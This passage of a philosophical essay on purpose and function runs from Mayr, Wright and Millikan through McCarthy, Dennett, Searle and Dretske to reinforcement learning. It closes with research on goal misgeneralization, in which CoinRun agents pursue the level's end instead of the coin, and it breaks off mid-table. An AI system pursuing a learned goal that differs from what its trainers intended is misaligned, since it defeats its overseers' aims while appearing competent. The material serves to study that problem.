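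Mayr explained goal-directed behaviour by a *genetic program*, an idea he took from computing. The French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod, who were working out how cells switch genes on and off, introduced the same idea in 1961. *The Idea of Teleology* (Mayr, 1992) defines a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. Mayr called a process teleonomic if it owes its goal-directedness to such a program. A program is material and exists before the behaviour begins, so the turtle's goal is already in her when she leaves the water, and no future event has to cause her behaviour.

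On Mayr's account, a program can leave some things to be learned. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species and has never seen another cowbird, yet it seeks them out as soon as it is independent. According to Mayr, its program specifies what a cowbird is like. A gosling's program specifies only that it should learn what to follow, and the newly hatched gosling follows the first moving object it can, usually its mother. He also suggested that when a turkey displays to a hen, the instructions are in its nervous system, which developed under the control of its genes, so DNA does not have to control each movement directly.

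Mayr thought that the idea of a program also ruled out purpose in things that merely come to an end. A river reaches the sea and a hot iron cools, but only natural laws and outside conditions determine where they finish. He also declined to equate purpose with negative feedback, which he regarded as a device for carrying out a program. A thermostat keeps a room at the temperature a person has chosen, whereas in an animal the program sets the goal. Powers's hierarchy of control systems could then end with the genes, which would supply the first goals.

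Mayr restricted teleonomy to processes, so a torpedo in storage is not teleonomic, though it could become so once launched. Evolution isn't teleonomic either, because natural selection favours what has already worked and is not directed at future goals. He therefore placed teleonomy among proximate causes. Oddly, this makes "she came ashore to lay her eggs" an explanation of how the turtle works, and leaves natural selection out. Mayr himself found it hard to keep proximate and ultimate causes apart, and in a recorded interview he gave a bird's genetic program as an example of an ultimate cause. He could have said that running the program is proximate and that its origin is ultimate, but then it matters whether the running or the origin makes the behaviour goal-directed.

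### What survived from cybernetics

Pittendrigh and Mayr both credited cybernetics with the breakthrough, but Nahas concludes that neither kept its most distinctive features. The 1943 paper had treated purpose as a kind of behaviour and had compared animals with self-correcting machines. Pittendrigh's tidy room, however, has no behaviour. Mayr came closer because he insisted on processes, but he located the source of purpose in one part of the animal. He mainly compared its DNA with a computer program, rather than a turtle's swimming with a torpedo's steering. Like the cyberneticists, both men wanted to speak of ends without backward causation.

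They had a similar difficulty with intrinsic purpose. Programs usually have programmers, and in 1993 Pittendrigh wrote that the genome was the program and "Darwin's Demon was the programmer", the demon being an imaginary selector who stands for natural selection. If the demon existed, the purposes would be its own, but if it is a metaphor, Nahas argues, the purposes it gives organisms are metaphorical too. He also follows the historian Evelyn Fox Keller, who noticed that biologists described genes both as regulating and as being regulated. If it takes a whole cell to read the DNA, it isn't obvious that the DNA controls the cell.

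Mayr answered the worry about the programmer by saying that a program's origin is irrelevant to whether it is a program, much as Perry had separated a mechanism's origin from its operation. But then something other than its origin has to make laying eggs the goal of the turtle's program. As with Scheffler's cat, there are too many candidates for the goal. Nesting also leaves tracks in the sand and provides meals for raccoons, and it produces tracks more reliably than it produces living young.

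Mayr wrote that natural selection constantly adjusts a program according to the value of the end points it achieves. Turtles have their nesting program because earlier turtles laid eggs that hatched, not because they left tracks. This seems to be the right way to distinguish the two results, but it depends on the program's history, which Mayr had kept out of the definition.

### Wright's formula

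The American philosopher Larry Wright put that kind of history at the centre of his account, first in the article "Functions" (1973) and then in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). Godfrey-Smith remarks that philosophers of the 1960s had become used to definitions of function at least six lines long, and that what was most striking about Wright's was its simplicity. For the function of a thing X to be Z, it must meet two conditions:

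- (a) X is there because it does Z;
- (b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Philosophers usually test the formula on the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Both are consequences of having a heart, so both meet condition (b). But animals have hearts because hearts pump, and would have them even if hearts were silent, so only pumping meets condition (a). The noise is useful to doctors, but that doesn't explain why anyone has a heart.

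Wright's example of oxygen shows why condition (b) is needed. Oxygen is in our blood because it combines readily with haemoglobin, the protein that carries it. But combining with haemoglobin is not its function, because that is how oxygen gets into the blood in useful amounts, not a result of its being there. Its function is to take part in the reactions that release energy from food.

| Thing and effect | Is it there because it does this? | Is this a consequence of its being there? | Function? |
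|---|---|---|---|
| Heart: pumping blood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heart: making a noise | No | Yes | No |
| Oxygen in the blood: combining with haemoglobin | Yes | No | No |
| Oxygen in the blood: releasing energy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Condition (a) avoids the old trouble about time because earlier hearts did the pumping that explains a present one. A heart starts to form in an embryo before it has pumped anything, so its own pumping can't have brought it into existence. But the pumping of earlier hearts kept the embryo's ancestors alive long enough to have young, and the young inherited genes for building hearts. Each step is an ordinary efficient cause that comes before its effect. "The heart is there because it pumps" is short for this history.

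A calculation shows how such a history can work without anyone's foresight and without turtles knowing anything about raccoons. Suppose that half the females in an ancestral population cover their eggs and half leave them exposed, and that daughters do as their mothers did. If females that cover their eggs leave 1.1 surviving daughters for every one left by the others, then after 50 generations they outnumber the others by 1.1<sup>50</sup> to one, or about 117 to one. By then more than 99 per cent of females cover their eggs, and they do so because covering protects eggs.

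The philosopher Elliott Sober doubted that selection explains anything about an individual. If a school admits only children who can read, he argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), its admission rule explains why everyone in the classroom can read but not why Sam can. Similarly, selection may explain why turtles cover their eggs, but this turtle covers hers because she inherited the habit from her mother. Karen Neander, an Australian philosopher, replied that selection also affects which traits can arise in the first place. An eye takes many mutations. If the second occurs once in a million births, it may never occur while only ten animals have the first, but it will probably occur soon after selection has spread the first to millions. So selection helps explain why there are animals with eyes at all, including any particular one. Neander's argument works better for eyes and hearts than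 for a habit that could have appeared in one step.

The Nature Institute's *Natural Selection and the Purposes of Life* quotes the philosopher David Buller, who reported a consensus in 1999 that natural selection lets us analyse function in terms of efficient causes alone. The essay objects that biologists then feel free to ignore the aims of organisms themselves. Nahas makes a related objection, that the products of selection cannot be teleological if selection aims at nothing, but this assumes that every purpose has to come from an earlier purpose, which Wright denied. The Nature Institute's objection is harder to dismiss, because Wright's formula can explain what a turtle's nesting behaviour is for and may still leave open whether the turtle is trying to do anything.

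### A leaking hose

Christopher Boorse attacked the formula in "Wright on Functions" (1976) with a non-biological counterexample. A scientist connects a laser to a supply of poisonous gas with a rubber hose. He notices that the hose has split, but he breathes in the gas and collapses before he can mend it. The split is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas results from the split. The split therefore meets both of Wright's conditions, although nobody would say that its function is to release gas.

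Mark Bedau, who argued that goals have to be good for something, found a case that involves no people. A stick floats down a stream and touches a rock. The water flowing round the stick forms a backwash that pins it to the rock. The stick produces the backwash by being there, and it stays there because of the backwash, but it doesn't follow that the stick is for making backwash.

These cases show that condition (a) is too easy to meet, because anything meets it if one of its effects prevents its removal. The hearts in Wright's explanation have a more particular history. They are copies of earlier hearts, and animals whose hearts pumped well left more young than those whose hearts pumped badly. The split in the hose is not a copy of earlier splits, and no population of sticks competed for the place on the rock.

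In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the American philosopher Ruth Millikan defined what she called a *proper function*. Roughly, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that had a certain effect, and if it exists partly because they had that effect. Neander independently developed a version closer to biologists' usage, in which a trait's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for doing. Philosophers now call this a *selected effect*.

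The new condition rules out the hose and the stick but not every lifeless example. Bedau considered a suggestion by the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith about clay, whose crystals can pass on flaws in their structure as they grow. Suppose that some flaws make clay stickier, so that it dams streams, dries out in the shallow pools and blows away as dust to start new deposits. Sticky clay might then spread by something much like natural selection. Bedau thought it would still have no purpose, because spreading does the clay no good. A supporter of selected effects could agree that the clay gains nothing and still say that its stickiness has a function. That position is consistent, but it implies that something can have a function without being alive or having interests. It also leaves open whether training a computer program counts as a selective history.

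The condition can also seem too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* notes that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba (1982) would deny that digging sand is a function of a turtle's flippers, because flippers evolved for swimming and turtles only later used them to dig. But once turtles were digging with flippers, those that dug badly would have left fewer young. Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed in 1994 that a function depends on why selection has *recently* maintained a trait, whatever first produced it. On his version, flippers can be for both swimming and digging, and the human appendix could have lost a function it once had.

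### A heart that cannot pump

The function of a heart is to pump, even though a diseased heart may be unable to pump properly. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) calls functions normative, meaning that things ought to perform their functions and that failing to do so is a kind of error. Definitions of goals by stability have trouble accounting for this. If an animal's kidneys fail, its blood no longer tends to return to the usual concentration of water. We could say that the animal has lost that goal, or that it now tends towards a different state, such as death, but neither description implies that the kidneys are faulty.

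The selected-effect account allows for faults because it defines a thing's function by its history rather than, as Millikan puts it, by its present properties or dispositions. A diseased heart has the function of pumping because it is a copy of hearts that spread by pumping, even if it has never pumped properly itself. A function also need not be what usually happens. Almost every sperm fails to fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still the function of sperm, because the few that succeeded are the reason sperm exist today.

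Millikan also uses copying to explain why the diseased organ still counts as a heart. It developed from the same inherited plan as working hearts, in roughly the same place and from the same tissues, but something went wrong along the way. If a heart were just any organ that pumps blood, an organ that couldn't pump would not be a heart at all, even a defective one.

The main rival theory is Robert Cummins's *causal-role* account. As *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes it, a thing's function is the part it plays in what a larger system does. The heart has the function of pumping because its pumping helps to explain how blood circulates. The account does not rely on the past, so it suits a physiologist who wants to know how a body works and has no interest in its ancestors. But if we analyse how a tumour spreads, the cells that break away from it have a function in that process, though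 doctors would not say they are working properly. Cummins largely accepted this because he was explaining how systems do things, not why their parts exist.

William Harvey knew what the heart was for when he described the circulation of the blood, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. This is an objection to the claim that "function" means an effect of past selection. Millikan replied that she meant her definition as a discovery, like the discovery that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, and not as a report of what people have in mind when they use the word. People knew a great deal about water before they knew it was H<sub>2</sub>O. Neander replied that she was analysing the concept used by modern biologists, which may differ from Harvey's. Her reply explains less than Millikan's, because Harvey and a modern cardiologist seem to agree about what the heart is for, and it would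 be surprising if they were talking about different things.

### The turtle made by lightning

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turning its matter into an exact double of himself. He was interested in whether the double would have thoughts, but the case is just as awkward for theories of function. Suppose the lightning produces an exact double of our turtle instead. The double crawls up the beach, digs, lays fertile eggs and covers them, and her heart pumps exactly as the original's does. But on the selected-effect account her heart isn't for anything, because it was not copied from any earlier heart and has no history of selection behind it.

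Most people find this hard to believe. A vet who examined both turtles would describe their hearts in the same way and treat a blocked artery in either as a fault. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter defended a theory that fits the vet's judgement better, which they call a cousin of "goal theories" such as Boorse's. They held that a feature has a function if it tends to help its owner survive in its natural habitat. The double's heart has this tendency from the first beat. But a heart too damaged to pump lacks it, so their theory has more trouble than Millikan's with diseased organs.

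Millikan and Neander accepted that such a double would have no functions, and both defended this view in 1996 papers. Millikan argued that biological kinds depend on history. A lump of metal that happened to look exactly like a Roman coin would not be one, and likewise the double is not strictly a turtle, nor is the thing in her chest strictly a heart. Neander's paper, "Swampman Meets Swampcow", compared the case with that of an accidental cow. They could add that the vet's habits come from a world in which everything built like a turtle has turtles for ancestors. Structure is an excellent guide to history there, so it is no surprise that our intuitions follow structure even in an imaginary case where the usual history is missing.

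I think a reader can accept all of this about the word "function" and still be uneasy about purpose.

 

The double turtle turns back towards the sand if a wave pushes her off course, and she goes round a log that lies in her way. Her behaviour is teleonomic by Mayr's definition, because her cells contain the same program and he held that a program's origin is irrelevant. By Neander's account, nothing in her has a function. These conclusions are compatible, because Mayr's is about the goal of her behaviour and Neander's is about the functions of her parts. But the objection to Mayr applies again, since without a history nothing makes the eggs, rather than the tracks, the goal of her program.

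The theories based on self-maintenance could assign functions to some of the turtle's parts. Her cells start replacing their enzymes at once, so by Mossio and Bich's account, parts such as her heart would soon acquire functions. Nesting would not, because like the salmon's journey, it does nothing to keep her alive. If her eggs hatch, though, her daughters will exist partly because her flippers dug a nest. After enough generations in which better diggers leave more young, digging will be a selected effect in her descendants.

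## The thermostat: when is it right to ascribe beliefs and goals?

A heating engineer may say that a thermostat in a draught thinks the room is colder than it is. Anyone who hears this knows to move the thermostat and leave the furnace alone. The remark is useful whatever the thermostat's history, though it may still be false.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He added that the ascription is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He chose the thermostat as an example partly to provoke people who thought all such talk was sloppy.

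### Three beliefs and a goal

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. In between, it leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribed to it the goal that the room should be OK and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. The thermostat doesn't have to understand the concept "too cold", because "the room is too cold" is a sentence in our language that we use only to pick out one of the thermostat's states.

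McCarthy also proposed criteria for judging such ascriptions. The machine's beliefs should be reasonably consistent, change sensibly as new information comes in, and explain its behaviour as the pursuit of its goals. We should ascribe no more than we need, so we ascribe no beliefs to a stone. Complexity isn't enough to justify ascribing beliefs, since a car is more complex than a thermostat but McCarthy found it hard to say what a car might believe. He compared the method to solving a cryptogram, where two different solutions may fit a very short message but almost never fit a long one.

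McCarthy gave an example from his own house. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. A plumber would check a different part of the system for each of these explanations. If someone had cut the wires to the furnace, McCarthy would still have said that the thermostat knew the room was cold, because this description would also help a repairer find the fault.

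An engineer could describe all these faults without mentioning beliefs, and McCarthy agreed that nobody needs beliefs to understand a simple thermostat. Ascribing beliefs is more useful for more complicated machines. Even with the complete text of a program, we may be unable to observe its present state, and simulating it might be a billion times too slow.

McCarthy argued that beings who knew all the physics of their world would have the same difficulty. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is on or off, and a fixed rule sets its next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. Some patterns of cells can work as computers. McCarthy imagined robots that were made of such patterns and knew both the rule and the starting state of the whole grid. Their simulations would run more slowly than the grid itself, so the robots would never catch up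 with the present. No shortcut could work for every pattern, because a robot could use it to predict its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy thought that to deal with one another, the robots would have to assume that each does what it believes will achieve its goals.

If he was right, we would still need to talk about goals even if we had better physics. But he called his reasons for ascribing beliefs epistemological, meaning that they concern the limits of what an observer can find out. They show why we might have to use a machine's goal to predict what it does, but they leave open whether the goal explains its behavior.

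### The hunk of metal on the wall

The philosopher John Searle thought McCarthy's claim about thermostats was absurd. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is best known for the "Chinese room" thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what the symbols mean. Since the man does everything a computer running the program would do, Searle inferred that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

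Searle took it as a starting point for studying the mind that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and he wrote that any theory that denies this is false. He admitted that he hadn't argued for this, but he worried that if "that hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs, then minds are everywhere, and the theory can no longer explain how a mind differs from a thermostat or a liver. He held that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and he saw nothing in a thermostat that could be any of these. He thought we describe machines in mental terms because our tools are extensions of our own purposes.

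McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never credited all machinery with beliefs, and he was right. He had written that most machines capable of solving problems seem to have beliefs, and Searle had extended the claim to telephones and light switches. McCarthy did think it proper to tell a child that a candle held under a thermostat will fool the thermostat into thinking the room is too hot. He compared ascribing beliefs to thermostats with counting 0 and 1 as numbers. Nobody needs a number system to deal with no objects or one object, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

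Zero deserves its place among the numbers because it obeys most of the same laws as the others, whereas the thermostat's states obey only a few of the principles that govern beliefs. A woman who believes that her room is cold may light the fire, put on a jumper, or do nothing because she likes the cold. She may also infer that the pipes could freeze. The thermostat's "belief" leads to one action and combines with no other belief. Searle was right that this is very little, but he needed to show that a machine whose states obeyed far more of these principles would still have no beliefs.

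### Predicting a clock, a chess player and a lectern

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett examined how we explain and predict behaviour by ascribing beliefs. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do.

In the *physical stance*, we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the *design stance*, we assume that the thing will work as designed. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, but if someone fills it with liquid helium, we have to go back to physics. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and then predict that it will act to get what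 it wants.

This last method works well for chess. A player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable. Even if we can't tell which of those a good player will choose, we can rule out most of the others, and we can do this for a person or a computer without knowing how either works inside.

Dennett claimed that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. This seems to make everything a believer. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett replied that the stance gains us nothing here, because we already knew what the lectern would do and made up its beliefs to fit. For people, animals and chess computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict what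 they will do.

As Bennett remarks in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, critics have attacked, often intemperately, the idea that a thing's beliefs depend on a stance we can choose whether to adopt. In *True Believers*, Dennett tried to discourage that reading of his view. He wrote that we are free to choose whether to use the stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

### A thermostat that knows about Winnipeg

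Dennett agreed that the simple thermostat hardly has beliefs about heat, because the same control device could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different parts. At most, we can say it believes something is too F or too G, and does K to correct this. Nothing inside the device makes F mean "cold" rather than "empty" or "slow".

Suppose we now give the thermostat more ways of finding out about the room. We add an eye that can recognise people huddled together and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. If it knows a little geography and learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. We also have it choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and check the weather stripping round the doors.

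Each addition to the thermostat makes it harder to use for anything else. The original could control a water tank perfectly well, but the modified one would not work there because it relies on detecting shivering people. Eventually only one interpretation makes sense of all the device's states, and Dennett says that it then has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. He finds no point between the simple thermostat and a human being at which real representation suddenly begins.

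Dennett recognised that the additions do not fully determine which room the thermostat's beliefs are about. If someone moved it overnight to an exact copy of the room, it could not detect the change, and nothing inside it could show which room its beliefs were about. That must depend on which room it is actually connected to. The same is true of people. Your belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in your cellar, even if an identical one exists on a distant planet.

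Searle had considered a similar proposal, to put the computer in a robot with a camera and moving limbs. He imagined himself inside the robot, matching Chinese symbols as before. Some of the symbols now come from the camera and others move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than he did in the room. This is a weak objection to Dennett, who ascribes the beliefs to the whole machine, not to the man inside it. Jonas's argument from the blindness of the torpedo's parts is weak for the same reason. Searle's reply to this kind of point was that the man could memorise all the rules, and so contain the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. McCarthy thought that the memorised process might then understand Chinese even though the man did not, with the two sharing one body like Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde.

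### What the Martians miss

If we ascribe goals only because we can't do the physics, goals may be no more than a convenience. Dennett tested this idea with an example he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict every human movement from the motions of particles. To them, we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. Do we therefore have no beliefs from their point of view?

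Dennett thought that these Martians would still miss something real. They can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move on the dial and how his vocal cords will vibrate when he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But the effect on the market would have been much the same if he had used other fingers or other words, or if a colleague had placed the order. Martians who don't see this have missed a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it.

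He added a prediction contest between a human observer and a Martian. Mrs Gardner says on the telephone that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour and should pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian can predict this only by calculating an enormous number of events, including how the car brakes at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to anyone who did not know about beliefs and desires.

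However, a pattern can be real and useful for prediction without explaining anything. Drownings and ice-cream sales rise together in summer, so one can be used to predict the other, but only because hot weather raises both. Closing the beaches would reduce drownings without stopping people from buying ice cream. The broker's belief is different, because changing it would have changed what he did. If he had thought that General Motors was about to collapse, he would not have bought the shares, but he would still have bought them if he had dialled with his thumb. Dennett makes much the same point when he writes that what people do at certain moments depends on what they believe or want, not on the countless other ways in which they may be alike or different. This seems enough to make beliefs and goals explanatory as well as predictive.

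Dennett thought it beyond doubt that people's behaviour has a pattern that can be described in terms of beliefs and goals. This pattern does not show how beliefs work in the brain. He thought some version of the claim that brains contain a matching pattern of sentence-like states would probably turn out to be true, but that nobody should assume it. He also accepted that the pattern in behaviour has gaps. When someone deceives himself, two accounts of what he believes may fit equally well, and then there may be no fact about which is right.

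Bennett thought that Dennett had said too little about which patterns justify ascribing beliefs and goals, and warned that without a theory the intentional stance becomes "a kind of dim poetry". Suppose that one monkey gives a call and another runs into the trees. The caller may want its companion to believe that there is a leopard, or only to run into the trees. We can begin to tell which only if a leopard sometimes makes a different response appropriate, such as keeping still, and the caller then tries to bring about that response instead. Dennett's stance does need some such test, because a vague enough list of beliefs and desires can be made to fit almost anything.

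### The sleeper and the robot

Searle's remark that tools extend our purposes relies on a distinction between two kinds of *intentionality*, the property of being about something. A red traffic light means "stop" because people decided it should, so its intentionality is *derived*. A person's thoughts supposedly have *original intentionality*, which they don't get from anyone else. On this view, the thermostat's goal is really the householder's, because the householder sets the reference signal.

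Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He began by imagining moving an American drinks machine, which accepts quarters, to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa had the same weight, size and metal as the American coin. The machine itself hasn't changed, and both coins still put it into the same state. But accepting a quarter is now the mistake, rather than accepting a balboa, because the owners' purposes determine which coins are the right ones. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had told Dennett that such cases were irrelevant to minds because artefacts have only derived intentionality.

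Dennett therefore described a more impressive artefact. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You cannot rely on your descendants to look after the capsule, so you build a robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger, and it may have to compete or form alliances with robots protecting other sleepers. Since you will be unconscious, it must make its own plans. Some may take a century, and some may be bad for you. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission.

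Defenders of original intentionality say this robot has only derived goals, because you built it to keep you alive. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described animals, including people, as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argued that if being a survival machine makes the robot's goals derived, then ours are derived too, from natural selection. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled his surprise that philosophers dismissed or ignored this suggestion, since he thought the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

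But they had a good reply. The sleeper wants to stay alive and designs the robot for that purpose, while genes and natural selection have no wants or plans. Fodor later made a similar objection, that Mother Nature has no mind and so can't intend anything. Dennett had seen the problem himself, and asked how literal intentionality could depend on something merely metaphorical. He answered that selection can favour a trait for one of its effects without representing the reason. That may be enough for a selected effect, but it does not supply an earlier intention from which ours could derive. If nothing meant anything before there were animals, then animals' intentionality is original at least in the sense that it came first.

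This reply supports the view that humans have purposes of their own, but it gives little reason to think the robot has none. Parents may have a daughter so that someone will take over the farm, but if she becomes a dancer, her wish to dance is still her own. If a creature's purposes can differ from its creator's, the fact that somebody built the robot doesn't show that all its goals are derived from its builder's.

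Critics of the robot therefore need some other difference between it and us. Searle found one in the brain's causal powers, which he thought no program could supply by itself. He accepted that a machine with the same powers could think, and considered it an empirical question whether other materials could have them. But he didn't identify the powers, so we can't check the robot for them. He also held that we would stop ascribing a mind to a robot once a formal program accounted for its behaviour. But the Martians could account for our behaviour without mentioning minds, and Searle would hardly have agreed that we had none.

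### Why the switch has these wires

The philosopher Fred Dretske looked for the difference in how a system came to be wired as it is. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he tried to show how the meaning of an inner state could affect what the state does. Often it has no effect. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the glass would have broken whatever her words meant. The stored voltage in a cruise control raised the same worry, because it moves the throttle in the same way whatever it stands for.

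Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause for any movement. A *triggering cause* makes the movement happen now. A *structuring cause* explains why the system is arranged so that this kind of trigger produces this kind of movement. When a thermostat's metal strip bends and lights the furnace, the triggering cause is the fall in temperature. The structuring cause is that an engineer connected the strip to the furnace rather than to a garage door opener.

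The strip's shape indicates the temperature, but it is the engineer's belief that it does so that explains why he wired it as he did. If he had picked up a faulty strip that did not respond to heat, and had believed that it did, he would have wired it in the same way.

Dretske argued that an animal that learns needs no such engineer. Suppose a tone sounds half the time, and a rat that presses a lever gets food only while the tone is sounding. If some state of the rat's brain occurs exactly when the tone does, every press during that state brings food and no press at other times does, so learning can connect the state to pressing. If the state occurred at random, half the presses would bring food whether the rat was in that state or not, so there would be nothing to learn. The state comes to cause pressing because it indicates the tone, even if nobody knows that it does.

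| System | Triggering cause | Structuring cause | Does what the inner state indicates explain the wiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The room cools | An engineer's work | Only through the engineer's beliefs |
| Trained rat | The tone sounds | Past presses that brought food | Yes |

Dretske held that once learning has given the state this job, the state has the function of indicating the tone and can therefore be wrong. A similar noise from the corridor may trigger it, and the rat will press the lever and get no food. He explained goals similarly. The rat learned to press because pressing brought food and the rat was hungry, so "it presses to get food" refers to a real cause of its present behaviour. That cause lies in the past, as in Perry's explanation of purpose by trial and error. On this account, ascribing a goal to the rat helps explain its behaviour as well as predict it.

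A drawback of Dretske's account is that it leaves out much animal behaviour. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. Dretske thought that inherited genes explain the chick's wiring and that selection among its ancestors does not, much as Sober had argued about individuals. In a letter that Dennett quotes, Dretske accepted that there are therefore no innate beliefs. Dennett was content to say that the chick's behaviour has a purpose even if the chick has no idea what it is.

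Fodor found another difficulty in Dretske's earlier work. If a state acquires its meaning during training and can be mistaken only afterwards, something has to mark the end of training. Dretske could say that the change is gradual, but then for a while it would be unclear whether a lever press that brings no reward is a mistake or part of the rat's training.

A more serious worry is that structuring causes are in the past by the time the rat acts. If lightning made a double of a trained rat, like the double of the turtle, the double would press the lever at the same tone. Dretske would have to say that it has no beliefs or goals yet, because nothing it has learned explains its wiring. Dennett could apply the intentional stance to both rats with equal success, and would find the same pattern in each. Dretske can fairly answer that the original rat's history explains why the tone makes it press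 at all, which prediction does not. But most people would say that the double, too, is pressing the lever to get food, which Dennett's account allows and Dretske's does not.

Dennett also doubted that learning or selection could give a state one definite meaning. Many animals have nerve cells that respond to shapes with a vertical line of symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg pointed out that, before there were buildings, such a shape was usually another animal facing the viewer. The cells could therefore be taken to indicate either symmetry or that another animal is looking. Dennett thought that we could prefer the second answer because it makes sense of what the cells are for, but that no further fact settled the choice.

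Dennett rejected any contrast between people with original intentionality and artefacts without it. Dretske wrote to him that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it when it was first made. On Dretske's view, the sleeper's robot would start with its builder's goals and might acquire some of its own by learning from what happened to it before 2401.

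## Trained software agents: whose goal does a learning system pursue?

The sleeper's robot was imaginary, but engineers do build software that learns from what happens to it. One method, *reinforcement learning*, lets a program try different actions and makes it more likely to repeat those that are rewarded. The torpedo's designers built in its behaviour by connecting its listening device to its rudder so that it would turn towards noise. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose what to reward and how the program should change in response, but they don't write the behaviour itself, and it may surprise them.

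### Learning from reward

Suppose a program plays a video game in which a character jumps over pits to reach a coin. At each moment the program receives the picture on the screen and chooses an action. Its *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. These numbers start out more or less random, so at first the character moves haphazardly.

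The *reward* is a number that measures success, such as 10 for getting the coin and 0 for anything else. The agent may get the coin long after the jump that made it possible, so many systems also learn a *value estimate*, a prediction of how much reward is still to come. Engineers call the part that chooses actions the *actor* and the part that makes this prediction the *critic*.

Say the character reaches a pit, the policy gives jumping a 50 per cent chance, and the value estimate is 5. The character jumps and goes on to get the coin, earning 5 more than predicted. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make jumping slightly more likely at similar pits and to raise the value estimate. If the character had walked into the pit, it would have earned nothing, 5 less than predicted, and the algorithm would have made walking less likely. After millions of adjustments, the character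 rarely falls in.

This is trial and error of the kind Perry had in mind, except that the algorithm strengthens the actions that came before a good result whether or not they helped cause it.

The reward also affects the program only during training. A program that plays from pictures never receives the reward as an input, and if engineers switch the reward off after training, the program plays just as before. So the fact that reward shaped a policy is not enough to show that the policy seeks reward.

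### A coin in the wrong place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to test how well agents handle levels they didn't see in training. The character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles between them kill the character on contact. The agent earns a reward only by collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on as many different ones as its trainers like.

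Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with the coin in its usual place, next to a wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was somewhere else the character could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

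The CoinRun agent kept its skills but used them to go to the wrong place. The researchers called this *goal misgeneralization* and distinguished it from a capability failure, in which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings dies or gets stuck.

Counting only how often the agent got the coin would have hidden much of this. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. A character running to the right often bumps into the coin, and the small difference may be due only to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

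The failure was fairly easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better if the coin's position was random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. When Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), they scattered the coins over the last fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. These remedies worked because the trainers knew to separate the coin from the end of the level. In a more complicated task, trainers might not think of such a difference until the agent had acted on it.

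### The coin, the wall or the right

In the original training levels, an agent that sought the coin would have earned the same reward as one that sought the end wall or kept moving right. Scheffler's cat had too many possible goals for the same reason, but researchers can redesign a video game to separate the possible goals. Langosco and colleagues first moved the coin, then replaced the end wall with one the character could pass through.

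| Level | Behaviour of a coin-seeker | Behaviour of a wall-seeker | Behaviour of a right-mover | What the agent did |
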